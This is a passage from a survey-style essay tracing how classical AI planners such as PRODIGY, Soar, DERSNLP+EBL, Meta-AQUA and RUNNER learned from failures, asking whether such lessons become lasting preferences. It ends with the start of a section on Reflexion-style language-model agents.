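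STATIC produced good control rules for PRODIGY without the planner having failed at anything, which makes failure look even less important. If a dislike builds up through bad experiences, a rule that a program can derive without any experience is a poor candidate for one.

It is less clear whether the lesson or the task takes priority. In FAILSAFE-2, the task overrides the censors, though only after a delay. A PRODIGY rejection rule removes an option, so if its conditions were too broad, the planner could fail at a problem it would have solved before learning the rule. The lesson would then have overridden the task, as a strong preference might, but restoring the missing condition would correct the error.

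FAILSAFE-2's goal-ordering rules are harder to correct, because it has no way to change a bad one. To avoid the worst cases, it learns these rules only if the user has declared that the domain's goals can be achieved one at a time in some order. If the user is wrong, the rules may contradict each other and leave the planner with no goal it can put first.

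## Costs and misapplied lessons as memories grew, 1988 to 1997

FAILSAFE-2's 283 censors about a robot moving between rooms hardly improved its planning. Bhatnagar and Mostow blamed forward search, but other researchers had already found that a large stock of lessons can slow a planner even when every lesson is correct. The planner has to check its stored rules against each new situation, which takes time whether or not a rule applies. A planner that stores cases may also retrieve one that looks suitable, follow it, and then have to undo the work.

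### When a correct rule is not worth keeping

Learned rules speed up a planner only if their total benefit exceeds the total cost of testing whether they apply, as Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) put it in *Acquiring effective search control rules*. Explanation-based learning already required a rule to use terms that are easy to check. But according to Zito-Wolf, Minton thought this requirement inadequate, because it took no account of what the finished rule costs to run. He replaced it with a quantity that PRODIGY could estimate while it worked, the rule's *utility*. Lecture notes from the University of Minnesota Duluth give his formula as:

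utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average cost of matching

The average saving is the time a rule saves when the planner uses it. The frequency is the probability that the rule applies when the planner tests its conditions. The cost of matching is the time the test takes. The three invented rules below show how these terms interact.

| Invented rule | Average saving | Frequency of use | Cost of matching | Utility per test |
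|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 milliseconds | 1 in 10 | 5 milliseconds | +15 milliseconds |
| B | 1,000 milliseconds | 1 in 500 | 5 milliseconds | −3 milliseconds |
| B, rewritten with simpler conditions | 1,000 milliseconds | 1 in 500 | 1 millisecond | +1 millisecond |

Rule B is true, and when it applies it saves five times as much time as rule A. The planner is still better off without it, because testing it takes 2.5 seconds for every second it saves. Learned knowledge can take more time to use than it saves, which is known as the *utility problem*. Rewriting the rule so that the planner can test it faster may make it worth keeping.

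The formula doesn't include how serious the original failure was, beyond the search time it wasted. A planner that follows it will discard a lesson from a severe failure that rarely recurs and keep one from a minor failure that recurs every day. People's dislikes often follow the opposite pattern, lasting after one severe experience but fading for minor daily annoyances.

The lecture notes add that a rule that almost matches wastes more time than one that is obviously irrelevant. If a rule has eight conditions and the first is false, the planner can stop there, but if only the eighth is false, it has to check them all.

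In Minton's tests, PRODIGY first learned rules from selected training problems. In a second phase, it estimated how much time each rule took and saved, without learning new ones. It then attempted test problems of gradually increasing difficulty. It typically kept about 20 per cent of the rules it had generated.

Minton examined what each part of the process contributed and found that PRODIGY needed both the filtering and an earlier step that shortened the rules. His paper on the results won a best-paper award at the 1988 AAAI conference, and he published a revised version as *Quantitative results concerning the utility of explanation-based learning* (1990).

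Zito-Wolf had two reservations. The shortening step relied on knowledge of each domain that PRODIGY had not learned, so the programmers deserve some of the credit for the improvement. The filter could also misjudge a rule, because useless rules reduce the savings it attributes to the good ones.

The value of a rule also depends on which other rules the planner has. If two rules prevent the same mistake, either is useful alone, but adding the second only increases the time spent testing rules. Gratch and DeJong's *COMPOSER* (1992) replaced PRODIGY's filter with a statistical procedure. It evaluates each candidate rule alongside the rules already in use, and adds it only when the evidence of a benefit reaches a preset level of confidence. It then re-evaluates the remaining candidates. This is more reliable, but it takes many more training problems.

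### Expensive chunks in Soar

PRODIGY's trouble came largely from having too many rules, whereas a single chunk could slow Soar down. Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom studied these *expensive chunks* in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and Its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (1990).

Suppose a chunk recommends a move when five roads in a row lead from the present location to the goal. Its conditions require a road from the present location to a second place, another from there to a third, and so on. If four roads leave every place, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, chains of roads to check, and only one of them may reach the goal. This kind of multiplication makes a chunk slow to match. Soar may lose more time checking whether the chunk applies than it saves by skipping a few steps of problem-solving.

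Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom responded by limiting how Soar could describe the world. The description has separate headings for the roads north, south, east and west, each with one entry, instead of a single heading "road" that lists four places. A chunk's conditions then specify a direction at every step, so Soar has only one chain to follow, and the work of matching grows in proportion to the number of conditions.

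The disadvantage is that each chunk covers less. A chunk for the route "north, north, east, north, east" doesn't help with a route that starts to the south, so Soar may have to learn many chunks that are quick to match in place of one that is slow to match. The narrower triggers also make the lessons less like general dispositions, and therefore less like preferences.

### When more experience makes a program slower

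Holder and Chaudhry, in *Simple Selection of Utile Control Rules in Speedup Learning*, measured what happens when a program keeps everything it learns. Their program answered queries by building proofs, and each rule it learned specified which fact or principle to try first for a particular kind of goal. The program counted how often each rule had helped and, when several applied, chose the one with the highest count.

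After each training problem, Holder and Chaudhry tested the program on a separate set of problems and counted the comparisons it made between goals and stored rules or facts. In one domain, a simple parser for English sentences, the average count over 90 trials rose slightly after the first training problem, fell to its lowest point after the fourth, and then rose steadily up to the eighteenth. In a partly artificial domain about family relationships, the count was lowest after three training problems.

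Holder and Chaudhry explain the curve by how often different problems occur. The program meets the common kinds early and learns the rules that matter most. Later problems mostly add rules for rare situations, which the program has to search through every time. They compare this to *overfitting*, in which a statistical model fits accidental patterns in its training data and does worse on new data.

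Their experiments with blocks suggest that the variety of problems matters more than the number. When every problem was to build a tower two blocks high, the program learned all the rules it needed from the first one, and further training had no effect. When the problems included towers of two, three and four blocks, the work needed to solve them eventually rose again, because rules that suited tall towers interfered with the search for ways to build short ones.

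The counts resemble a preference in that they grow with experience and affect how the program handles later problems. The program can choose a rule that has often succeeded even where another would be better. But a high count is closer to a habit, because the rule affects only how the program proves a goal it has already been given, not which goals it receives.

Holder and Chaudhry proposed that a program keep learning until its performance on separate test problems gets worse. This is simpler than measuring the utility of every rule, but it requires enough test problems to represent those the program will face later. Holder and Chaudhry had no theory for predicting when performance would begin to decline.

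### Does the planner need to fail at all?

Oren Etzioni raised a more fundamental objection to PRODIGY's method in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990). He argued that the method succeeds when PRODIGY can find nonrecursive explanations of its own behaviour. When the explanations are recursive, PRODIGY may need one rule for a pile of two blocks, another for three, and so on, and each rule takes time to match.

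Etzioni also predicted from his theory that STATIC, which uses no training problems, could match PRODIGY's own learning in some domains, and it did so in all of Minton's domains. Etzioni reports in *STATIC* that the program also acquired its rules 26 to 77 times faster than PRODIGY's learning did and sped up the planner by up to three times as much.

An analysis of the operators, however, can't show which problems the planner will meet most often, as training problems can. Pérez and Etzioni, in *DYNAMIC*, therefore combined the two approaches. Their program uses training problems to find where it needs a rule, then derives the rule by analyzing the operators, as STATIC does. When a few kinds of problem made up most of the work, its rules were almost four times as effective as STATIC's. On PRODIGY's original test domains, they were close to three times as effective as PRODIGY's own, and the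 program needed only a fraction of the training problems that PRODIGY did.

PRODIGY's rules often included irrelevant features of the training example, so they applied less often than they should have. By Minton's formula, this lowers their utility. In *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge*, Etzioni and Minton attribute this to how explanation-based learning (EBL) works. It finds the most general conditions under which one particular proof works, but another proof of the same conclusion might need fewer conditions.

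The traveller who swears off checked bags has the opposite problem, a lesson that is too broad because it has lost a condition. FAILSAFE-2's censors could also be too broad, but a planner that proves its rules more often learns lessons that are too narrow. As these lessons accumulate, the planner gets many small pieces of advice, and nothing in the process combines them into a general aversion.

### Which cases can a program forget?

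A planner like PRODIGY can discard any learned rule and still solve the same problems, given enough time, because it can always search for a plan without the rule. Deleting a case can do more damage in a planner like CHEF, which cannot invent a soufflé from first principles. If CHEF deleted its only soufflé recipe, it would have nothing suitable to adapt.

When memory becomes too large, a simple policy is to delete cases at random. Another is to delete those with the lowest utility, as PRODIGY does with rules. Neither guarantees that the program can still solve everything it could solve before. The utility policy can even select the wrong cases, because a case that nobody has needed for a year may be the only one of its kind.

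In *Remembering to Forget* (1995), Barry Smyth and Mark Keane considered a program's *competence*, the range of problems it can solve, as well as its speed. The *coverage* of a case is the set of problems that the program can solve by adapting it. The *reachability* of a problem is the set of cases that the program can adapt to solve it.

In an invented example, a program can adapt its strawberry soufflé recipe to make a raspberry one, but it cannot adapt its raspberry recipe to anything else.

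| Stored recipe | Requests it can meet | Requests per year | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry soufflé | Strawberry soufflé, raspberry soufflé | 20 | The program can no longer make strawberry soufflé |
| Raspberry soufflé | Raspberry soufflé | 50 | None, except that the program has to adapt the strawberry recipe |
| Duck dumplings | Duck dumplings | 1 | The program can no longer make duck dumplings |

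A policy based on frequency of use would delete the dumplings first, while Smyth and Keane's would delete the raspberry soufflé. They call the soufflé an *auxiliary* case, meaning that another case covers everything it covers. The other two recipes are *pivotal*, because no other case can solve the problem each one came from.

Cases that connect separate areas of coverage fall between these extremes, as do groups of cases that all do the same job. The program can safely delete all but one case in such a group. Smyth and Keane's policy deletes auxiliary cases first and pivotal cases last, so a program loses as little competence as possible.

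Under this policy, a program can keep a failure record that it seldom uses, which Minton's formula would not allow. Both approaches, though, keep a lesson for what it contributes to solving problems. Neither Minton nor Smyth and Keane proposed keeping a lesson because of how strongly the program should avoid the outcome.

### A case that leads the planner astray

A program can retrieve the wrong case even when the size of its memory is limited. CHEF's chocolate soufflé, for example, came out dry because CHEF started from a strawberry recipe. *Storing and Indexing Plan Derivations through Explanation-based Analysis of Retrieval Failures* (Ihrig and Kambhampati, 1997) presents DERSNLP+EBL, a planner that learns from this kind of mistake.

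DERSNLP+EBL stores the decisions that led to a plan rather than just the finished plan. Some decisions achieve a condition, for example by adding a step to load a package. Others order the steps so that one doesn't undo what another needs. On a new problem, the planner goes through the old decisions and repeats those that still make sense. It skips any that achieve a goal the new problem doesn't have.

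In Ihrig and Kambhampati's main example, a plane has to deliver a package to an airport. The stored case sends the plane from its starting point to the airport where the package is, then to the destination. The new problem adds a second package for the same destination, at an airport that isn't on this route.

During replay, the planner repeats all the old decisions before it does anything about the second package. Each one still makes sense, because the first package still has to be delivered. Ihrig and Kambhampati call the resulting partial plan, which contains the old route, the *skeletal plan*.

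The planner then tries to extend the skeletal plan to collect the second package. In the experiments, a plane cannot visit the same airport twice, so it can't leave its route for the package and then come back. The planner tries every available extension before it reconsiders any decision replayed from the old case. When all the extensions fail and it has to backtrack into those decisions, it treats the retrieved case as the wrong one.

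This order lets the planner trace a failure to the retrieved case. Everything in the skeletal plan came from that case, so if no extension of the plan works, the case must be at fault. If the planner had mixed old decisions with new ones, it would have been harder to tell which caused the failure.

Each failed extension ends in a contradiction. In one, the planner assumes that the second package is already at the destination, but in the starting state it is somewhere else. The planner explains the mistake by working back through its decisions, as in other explanation-based learning, to find the features of the problem that produced the contradiction. In this case, the task requires the package to be at the destination, and the package doesn't start there.

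The other failed extensions add the conditions that the package isn't already in the plane and isn't at an airport on the route. Together, these conditions show that the failure occurred because the problem includes another package for the same destination and the old route gives the plane no chance to pick it up. The explanation leaves out anything else in the new problem, such as a third package that is on the route.

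The planner changes the index by attaching this reason to the original case. Whenever it retrieves the case again, it checks whether the reason holds in the new problem and, if so, withholds the case. The case remains available for problems with only one package, where it works well.

After abandoning the old route, the planner keeps searching until it finds a plan for the whole problem. It removes decisions unrelated to the conflicting goals and stores the rest as a *repairing case*, directly beneath the case that failed. The next time the reason for that failure holds, the planner uses the repairing case instead.

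DERSNLP+EBL retrieves the repairing case through the case that failed, so it always checks the reason for the failure first. Kolodner's solver could retrieve the successful case directly and miss the warning in the failed one.

The planner can use the same repairing case more than once. Suppose there are three packages, and the second conflicts with both of the others. The planner withholds the single-package case for the first package and retrieves a repairing case that delivers the first and second together. The single-package case would also fail for the third package, so the planner retrieves the repairing case again to deliver the second and third together. It then merges the two plans so that the plane doesn't make the same flight twice.

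### How the memory stays small

DERSNLP+EBL stores a case for several goals only when cases for the separate goals have failed to combine. If it can extend a plan for delivering one package to include another without changing its earlier decisions, it stores no new case for the pair. Ihrig and Kambhampati share Smyth and Keane's aim of a small library that can still solve every problem, but they limit which cases are stored instead of deleting cases later.

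They illustrate the saving with an artificial domain, which is easier to follow as a list of errands. Suppose someone can do each errand by car or by bus. One errand is selling the car, which has to come first. If it is on the list, every other errand requires the bus. A record of going to the bank by car is therefore useful on most days, but not on the day of the sale.

A program that stored every combination of errands would soon have an enormous memory. Selling the car and 20 ordinary errands make 1,330 possible lists of three. DERSNLP+EBL needs at most 41 cases, one for each of the 21 errands alone and one for each of the 20 pairs that include the car sale. Once it learns that selling the car changes how to get to the bank, it doesn't need to relearn this for every list that includes both errands.

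To prevent an endless search, the planner limits the number of steps in a plan, and it ignores any extension that fails only because it reached this limit. Its explanation of a failure may therefore be incomplete, so it may withhold a case that would have worked. The planner can still solve the problem, but it may store an unnecessary duplicate. Ihrig and Kambhampati say that this did not matter in practice in their experiments, and that limiting the number of repairing cases would prevent runaway growth.

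### Testing retrieval with and without failure reasons

Ihrig and Kambhampati first tested the method in the artificial domain and in a delivery domain with eight packages, one plane and four cities. The planner solved the same problems in three ways: using its failure reasons when retrieving cases, choosing cases only by their similarity to the new problem, and planning from scratch.

The table gives the total computing time for each set of 30 problems, including retrieval. The planner solved every problem in all three ways.

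| Problems | With failure reasons | By similarity only | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, two goals | 1 second | 4 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Artificial, three goals | 2 seconds | 15 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Artificial, four goals | 3 seconds | 41 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Deliveries, two goals | 30 seconds | 34 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Deliveries, three goals | 146 seconds | 290 seconds | 402 seconds |
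| Deliveries, four goals | 32 seconds | 916 seconds | 2,967 seconds |

In the artificial domain, the planner took about twice as long when it chose cases by similarity as it did with no memory. None of these misapplied cases led directly to a solution. When it used failure reasons to choose cases, every retrieved case led to a solution. It then examined 150 partial plans over the 30 four-goal problems, compared with 2,340 when it relied on similarity.

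In the delivery domain, retrieving cases by similarity alone was still better than planning from scratch, because some of the retrieved cases worked. For four-goal problems, using failure reasons raised the share of successful retrievals from 70 to 100 per cent, so they took less time than three-goal problems, for which the share was 80 per cent. The few wrong retrievals accounted for most of the planning time.

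The experiment's design favours learning, however. Ihrig and Kambhampati chose domains in which goals interfere with each other and counted only problems for which the planner had found a similar case that had failed before, so retrieval by similarity alone was likely to do badly. The results show how much a failure reason saves when it is relevant, but not how often it would be relevant in ordinary use.

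Another experiment tested how well the planner combined several cases. It trained on 20 delivery problems with four goals each, and then attempted 30 new ones. It solved 87 per cent of the new problems in 2,465 seconds when it used its cases, compared with 67 per cent in 5,796 seconds when it planned from scratch.

The difference in time is hard to interpret. In the earlier tests, the planner gave up on a problem after 550 seconds. If a similar limit applied here, the ten unsolved problems would account for nearly all the time spent planning from scratch, and the four unsolved problems would account for most of the time spent planning with cases. The more informative result is therefore that the planner solved six more problems with cases. It is unknown how much longer it would have needed to solve them from scratch.

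The same experiment also ran the planner without the check that prevents repeated flights. The planner solved just as many problems and took slightly less time (2,198 seconds), but its plans averaged seven steps instead of six. Even correct cases can make plans worse if the planner simply combines them.

Storing advice with a case also reduces the time spent on matching. The planner UCPOP+EBL learned search rules from its failures and checked them at every choice point. On blocks problems with two to six goals, these checks took longer as training continued, which cancelled out the search time the rules saved. DERSNLP+EBL, which checks its failure reasons when it retrieves a case rather than at each search step, improved on the same problems after only ten training problems.

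### Could these experiments have found a change in goals?

None of these experiments looked for an effect on goals. Minton measured speed, and Holder and Chaudhry counted comparisons. Ihrig and Kambhampati recorded the number of problems solved and partial plans examined, computing time, solution length, and how much of each retrieved case the planner could use. In each experiment, the researchers set the goals as part of the problem.

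Ihrig and Kambhampati's results still provide some indirect evidence that their planner did not learn to avoid packages that were off its route. Such packages had often made it fail, but it solved every problem in the main delivery test. Its plans averaged 6.0 steps for two goals, 8.2 for three and 10.3 for four, exactly the same as when it planned from scratch. If it had learned to avoid these packages, it should have left some undelivered or made longer plans.

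This is to be expected from the design, because a retrieved case affects only where the planner searches first, and the planner accepts a plan only if it achieves all the goals. CHEF responds to a predicted failure by adding an avoidance goal to its list. DERSNLP+EBL instead learns when to trust a particular case. That lesson changes which case it retrieves but leaves the list of goals alone, so it never takes priority over the task's goals.

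The test could not detect a subtler change, in which the planner would still deliver every package it was told to but would choose different deliveries if given the choice. The researchers never gave it that choice, and it could not set its own goals.

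## Systems in which failures or reused plans gave rise to goals, 1989 to the 2010s

A few programs could change themselves more than DERSNLP+EBL could. After a failure, some altered a component that every later task would use, and some generated new goals. If failure lessons in classical AI ever became preferences, it should have happened in programs like these.

### Repairing the planner instead of the plan

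HACKER and CHEF traced a failure to the steps of the plan. Lawrence Birnbaum, Gregg Collins and their colleagues at Northwestern University thought the fault often lay in the planner. *Issues in the Justification-Based Diagnosis of Planning Failures* (Birnbaum, Collins and Krulwich, 1989) argues that a planner in an uncertain world will sometimes fail but shouldn't keep failing in the same way. After a failure, the planner should work out which of its assumptions was false.

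Some of those assumptions concern the planner itself. In *Model-based diagnosis of planning failures* (1990), Birnbaum, Collins and colleagues give the example of chemists who put a stopper in a test tube while heating it. When the stopper pops out, the noise reminds them to take the tube off the heat. The plan works only if they notice the pop and remember what it means. A planner that relies on such plans needs a model of its own attention and memory.

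The group's test program played chess. It had rules for recognizing threats and *focus rules* that specified where on the board to apply them. To save work, it looked only for threats that the last move might have created.

This left the program open to a *discovered attack*, in which a player moves one piece out of the way and opens a line for another. *Plan Debugging in an Intentional System* (Collins, Birnbaum and colleagues, 1991) works through an example in which the opponent advances a pawn one square, exposing the program's rook to a bishop. The program overlooks the threat, captures the pawn with its knight, and loses the rook.

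The program then checks its reasons for taking the pawn. It had concluded that no threat mattered more because it had detected none and assumed that it could detect them all. That assumption held only if it had a rule for every kind of threat and applied those rules to the right parts of the board. To find out which condition had failed, the program applies all its threat rules to the whole board. This time it detects the attack, so the threat rules are adequate, but the focus rules, which determine where they are applied, are too narrow. The program uses explanation-based learning to add a new focus rule. Collins and colleagues report that it was no longer caught by discovered attacks, whichever pieces were involved and wherever they stood.

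The program's diagnosis of a *fork* is more relevant to the question of preferences. A black pawn attacks White's rook and knight at once, and the program, playing White, can save only one. It saves the more valuable rook and loses the knight. On each turn, the program carries out the highest-priority plan in its queue. To save the knight, it would have needed a turn on which the plan to do so was in the queue, had the highest priority, and could still work.

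Birnbaum and colleagues describe three possible repairs. The program could save the knight later, if it could delay the capture, for example by putting the opponent in check. It could rank saving the knight above saving the rook. Or it could save the knight earlier by detecting the threat sooner. Only the last is possible in this position, so the program concludes that it should look for forks further ahead.

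The repair it rejects, changing the priorities, would have altered the ranking of two goals. If the program had made that change permanent, it would have given up rooks to protect knights in later games. Birnbaum and colleagues don't report the program repairing a failure this way, but their method of diagnosis includes it as an option, which neither HACKER's critics nor PRODIGY's rules did.

### What a shared repair changes

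A HACKER critic affects only programs that build towers, but a new focus rule affects every position in which the chess program looks for threats. Collins and colleagues compare this to a factory that finds a faulty product, where it makes more sense to find the fault on the assembly line than just to fix the product. They advise researchers to "debug the planner, not just the plan", because a better component helps every plan that uses it, even in another domain.

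The argument is sensible, but neither paper tests it. Both worked examples come from chess, and the papers don't give the number of games played or measure whether a lesson from chess helped with anything else. A shared component can also spread a bad repair as easily as a good one.

A repair to attention can indirectly affect the program's goals. The program forms a goal to block each threat it detects to its pieces, so detecting more threats leads to more goals. After the lesson about discovered attacks, it would rescue its rook in a position where it used to take the pawn. It still assigns rooks and pawns the same values and has only become better at detecting when it is about to lose one, though an opponent might think it had become more cautious.

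Many situations can therefore trigger the focus rule, but it governs where the program looks, which is a means of detecting threats. The rule has no effect when the program isn't looking for threats, and a detected threat still has to compete for priority with the program's other plans in the queue.

Birnbaum and colleagues also point out that a planner with a false belief about itself can sometimes make the belief true. A planner that wrongly expects to notice every threat in time can lower that expectation, or it can try to meet it by checking more often. They suggest that a planner could learn to pay closer attention when events move quickly, although they had not built this. In their proposal, the rate of checking depends on how fast threats develop, so it should fall again when events slow down. If the planner stayed just as watchful, it would have acquired something like an anxious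 temperament.

### Meta-AQUA's learning goals

*Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) describes Meta-AQUA, a program that adopted goals to learn, whereas the chess program repaired itself without adopting any. Meta-AQUA reads simple stories and tries to explain why things happen in them. Another program, Tale-Spin, writes the stories, many of which involve a musician called Elvis, his hidden marijuana and a visiting police officer.

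In one story, a police dog barks at a vase. Meta-AQUA has a rule that dogs bark only at living things that threaten them, so its tentative explanation is that the vase has somehow threatened the dog. The explanation given later in the story is that the dog had detected marijuana in the vase.

Meta-AQUA records its own reasoning and has a library of common reasoning errors. It finds the error pattern that fits this mistake and uses it to post two *learning goals*, which are goals to change its own knowledge. The first is to reconcile its definition of barking with what the dog did. The second is to separate the two explanations for barking so that it retrieves the right one in future.

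A planner then arranges Meta-AQUA's learning methods into a plan for meeting both goals:

1. Widen the definition of barking so that dogs can bark at any physical object.
2. Generalize the new explanation from this dog and this vase to dogs and containers.
3. Index the new explanation.
4. Adjust the indexes of both explanations so that they don't overlap.

The order matters for the same reason as in HACKER's tower. If Meta-AQUA indexed the explanations first, it would rely on a definition of barking that it was about to change. Cox and Ram themselves compare this ordering to stacking blocks, and their planner is a version of Nonlin, by Austin Tate, who also developed INTERPLAN. When a dog barks at a refrigerator in a later story, Meta-AQUA detects no anomaly and predicts that the police will find something inside.

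### Does planning to learn help?

Cox and Ram tested Meta-AQUA on six sequences of stories, 166 in all. It read each sequence once under each of three conditions, always starting with the same knowledge. In one condition, it posted learning goals and planned how to meet them. In another, it diagnosed its failures in the same way but applied the matching learning methods in random order, without posting goals. In the third, it learned nothing.

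For each odd or interesting event, Meta-AQUA earned one point for generating a question, another for any answer, and a third if the researcher judged the answer correct. The table includes details of the fourth sequence, which Cox and Ram singled out because its learning methods interfered with each other the most.

| Measure | Learning goals | Random order | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average points, all six sequences | 93.7 | 76.0 | 46.7 |
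| Points, fourth sequence | 91 | 60 | 46 |
| Correct answers, fourth sequence | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| Attempts to learn, fourth sequence | 8 | 26 | 0 |

On average, learning with goals doubled Meta-AQUA's score compared with no learning, while learning in random order raised it by about two-thirds. The version with goals scored highest in all six sequences, although its lead over the random-order version ranged from 4 to 37 points. Points were easy to earn, since even the version without learning got most of its total by asking questions. The gap in correct answers is wider. In one story, the random-order version scored 6 points and the version without learning scored 7, so learning in a bad order can be worse than not learning at all.

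Cox and Ram conclude that a program needs to decide explicitly what to learn, through learning goals or something equivalent. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the order of the learning methods matters. They didn't test a program that had no learning goals but used a sensible fixed order, such as always changing definitions before indexes, and it might have done just as well.

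### When a learning goal ends

Cox and Ram classify all of Meta-AQUA's learning goals as achievement goals. Each specifies a new state of the program's knowledge and is complete once the program reaches that state. In a footnote, they mention that a program could also have lasting goals about its own mind, such as never losing a strongly held belief, but they leave these out of their research.

If Meta-AQUA lacks the information it needs to learn from a failure, it can store the learning goal and return to it later. The goal can also change, as when the program tries to acquire an explanation and finds that it already has one it failed to retrieve. But once the learning plan has run, Meta-AQUA goes back to the story. Cox and Ram had not implemented the step that would check whether the learning had worked, so in practice the goal ends when the plan finishes.

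On the four checks, a learning goal has a narrow trigger, a particular failure of reasoning, and lasts a short time. Its object is an end of a sort, since it directs the program to acquire knowledge and not just to perform a step differently. It also takes priority for a while, because Meta-AQUA stops reading in order to learn. The learning serves the task the program already had, which is understanding stories.

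The failure also has a longer-lasting effect on what Meta-AQUA treats as interesting. The program skims most of a story and tries to explain only what is odd or interesting. Some interests are built in, including sex, violence and loud noises. Anything connected with a concept the program has recently learned about also counts as interesting.

In the story after the one about the vase, a police dog barks at a rug. Meta-AQUA now allows for dogs barking at objects, so it could skim this event as unremarkable. It still generates the question of why the dog barked, because it has just learned about barking. It can't find an answer, since a rug is neither a living thing nor a container. When the story reveals that marijuana was under the rug, Meta-AQUA combines this with what it learned from the vase story and infers that dogs may bark at hiding places.

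This acquired interest is the closest thing to a preference in Meta-AQUA. It carries over from one story to the next and affects which questions the program pursues, even when nobody has asked about dogs. But it depends on how recently the program learned about the subject, which suggests that it fades. It also has the opposite effect from a dislike, because Meta-AQUA focuses more on police dogs after a mistake about them, whereas an embarrassed person might avoid the subject. Whether the program would choose another story about dogs is unknown, because Tale-Spin chose the stories.

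### Keeping bread in the house

After CHEF, Hammond turned to goals of keeping something true, which have no natural end. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, considers an agent that imposes order on its surroundings to make its own planning and learning more useful. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, add that an agent interacting with the same world for a long time can create regularities as well as discover them. Hammond, Converse and Grass (1995) treat the subject at greater length in *The stabilization of environments*.

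The link with failure is clearest in Converse and Hammond's *Preconditions and Appropriateness Conditions* (1992). They were working on RUNNER, whose agent performs everyday tasks in a simulated kitchen. Even a stored plan for making toast depends on more conditions than an agent could check. Converse and Hammond distinguish five ways to deal with a condition.

| What the agent does about the condition | Example |
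|---|---|
| Assumes it, because it is always true | Gravity works |
| Assumes it, because the agent's other plans keep it true | The power is on, because the agent pays the electricity bill |
| Checks it before starting | There is butter in the refrigerator |
| Already knows it | The agent remembers buying bread |
| Fixes it if necessary | The toaster is unplugged |

They propose that the agent should move conditions from one row to another as it gains experience. If a check always succeeds, the agent can drop it. If a large plan fails because of a condition in one of its parts, the agent should check that condition before starting the large plan. If the agent often needs a plan but finds the plan's conditions false, and it can control those conditions, it should consider an *enforcement plan* that keeps them true.

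Suppose the agent wants toast most mornings but keeps finding no bread. It could learn to look for bread first and make porridge if there is none, which would be a task strategy. With an enforcement plan, it would buy bread whenever the supply ran low, even on evenings when it was out on another errand and nobody wanted toast.

Unlike CHEF's avoidance goals, an enforcement plan takes effect without a request. It remains in force between breakfasts and applies whenever bread runs low, whatever the current task. The agent uses it to try to preserve a state of the world. By the definition used here, an enforcement plan is a standing preference, and repeated failures produce it.

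The preference for keeping bread in stock is instrumental, because the agent wants bread in order to make toast. If someone gave away the toaster, an agent that remembered why it bought bread could stop buying it, but Converse and Hammond's rules make it easy to lose the reason. Once the enforcement plan is working, there is always bread, so the agent drops bread from the conditions it checks before making toast. If the enforcement plan doesn't record which plan it serves, the agent then has no record of why it buys bread. None of their three rules ends an enforcement plan, either, so the agent could go on buying bread that nobody eats, like the traveller who never checks a bag because he has forgotten about the shared ride.

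The evidence is thin, however, because Converse and Hammond only suggest the rule and don't report a run in which RUNNER learned an enforcement plan. They also don't say what the agent should do when upkeep conflicts with its current task, so the priority check is inconclusive. An agent with a strong preference for having bread might leave soup to boil over so it could reach the shop before closing, which would be a serious fault.

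### Forming a goal after a surprise

From about 2010, researchers used the name *goal-driven autonomy* for designs in which an agent can change its goals while working. The agent compares what happens with what it expected, explains any difference, forms a goal in response, and ranks that goal against its existing ones. This resembles Meta-AQUA's sequence from failure to explanation to goal, but the new goal can concern the outside world.

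Burstein and Laddaga describe a related agent that drives a car around a simulated grid of city streets where they have placed unexpected obstacles. When the car or its surroundings behave unexpectedly, the agent temporarily acts on background safety goals while it learns to handle the new conditions.

A surprise activates safety goals that were already in the background. These goals seem like preferences, because a surprise can trigger them on any journey and they take priority over ordinary driving, but the surprise does not create them. The agent learns from the surprise how to drive in the new conditions, which is a strategy.

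A stronger candidate is an agent that learns which goal to form after which explanation. Meta-AQUA's designers set these links in advance by giving each pattern in its library of mistakes a list of learning goals. The program fills in the details, such as which two explanations to separate, but it can't form a kind of goal that isn't on the list. In some versions of goal-driven autonomy, the agent learns the links itself.

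Suppose a delivery robot's wheels start to slip, and it concludes that the floor is wet. On some earlier errands it kept going and fell over, while on others it looked for a dry route and arrived safely. It learns to respond to the explanation "wet floor" with the goal "get to dry floor", whatever it is carrying.

The lesson changes a goal directly and can interrupt the delivery. Its object and priority make it closer to a preference than anything CHEF or PRODIGY learned. But the goal lasts only until the robot reaches dry floor, and a slipping wheel is still part of its trigger. The robot would have acquired a dislike if it began to turn down errands to buildings with wet floors even when it could get around them safely.

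### Whose goals are they?

An obvious reply is that all these goals still serve ones that a designer supplied. The chess program looks for forks to protect its pieces, and Meta-AQUA posts learning goals to understand stories. The delivery robot can learn that dry floor is the better choice only if it is told that arriving is better than falling over. In each case, failure adds a new way to achieve an existing goal, even when the program represents that new way as a goal.

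The reply is right about where the goals come from, but whether they are preferences depends on whether they would end if the original goals did. People also acquire goals for the sake of other goals and then keep them. Someone may start saving money to buy a house and still hate spending it long after the house is paid for.

Meta-AQUA's learning goals pass that test easily. If nobody gave it stories, its expectations about stories could not fail, and it would have nothing new to learn. The robot's goal of reaching dry floor also depends on its original goal, as long as the robot keeps comparing outcomes and can unlearn the connection when falling over no longer matters. If the robot stopped learning after training, it would keep the goal of reaching dry floor even when falling over no longer mattered.

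The enforcement plan is the one most likely to continue after it stops being useful, because it acts between tasks and its success prevents the failures that would show the agent what the plan is for. To test this, Converse and Hammond would have had to let RUNNER learn to keep bread in the house, then take away the toaster and check whether RUNNER kept buying bread.

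## Failure lessons in language-model agents, 2023 to 2026

RUNNER could keep track of bread only because its programmers had given it a condition for having bread. A language-model agent doesn't need conditions like this because it reads its task and writes its actions as text, and it can store what it has learned as text too. In the systems below, the language model stays fixed, and everything the agent learns goes into a separate memory.

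### Notes for the next attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) describes an early agent of this kind. The agent attempts a task and receives a score or a success-or-failure signal. After a failure, the language model writes a short critique of the attempt, and the agent tries again with the critique in its prompt. On AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, the agents beat strong baselines by 22 percentage points after twelve rounds of learning.

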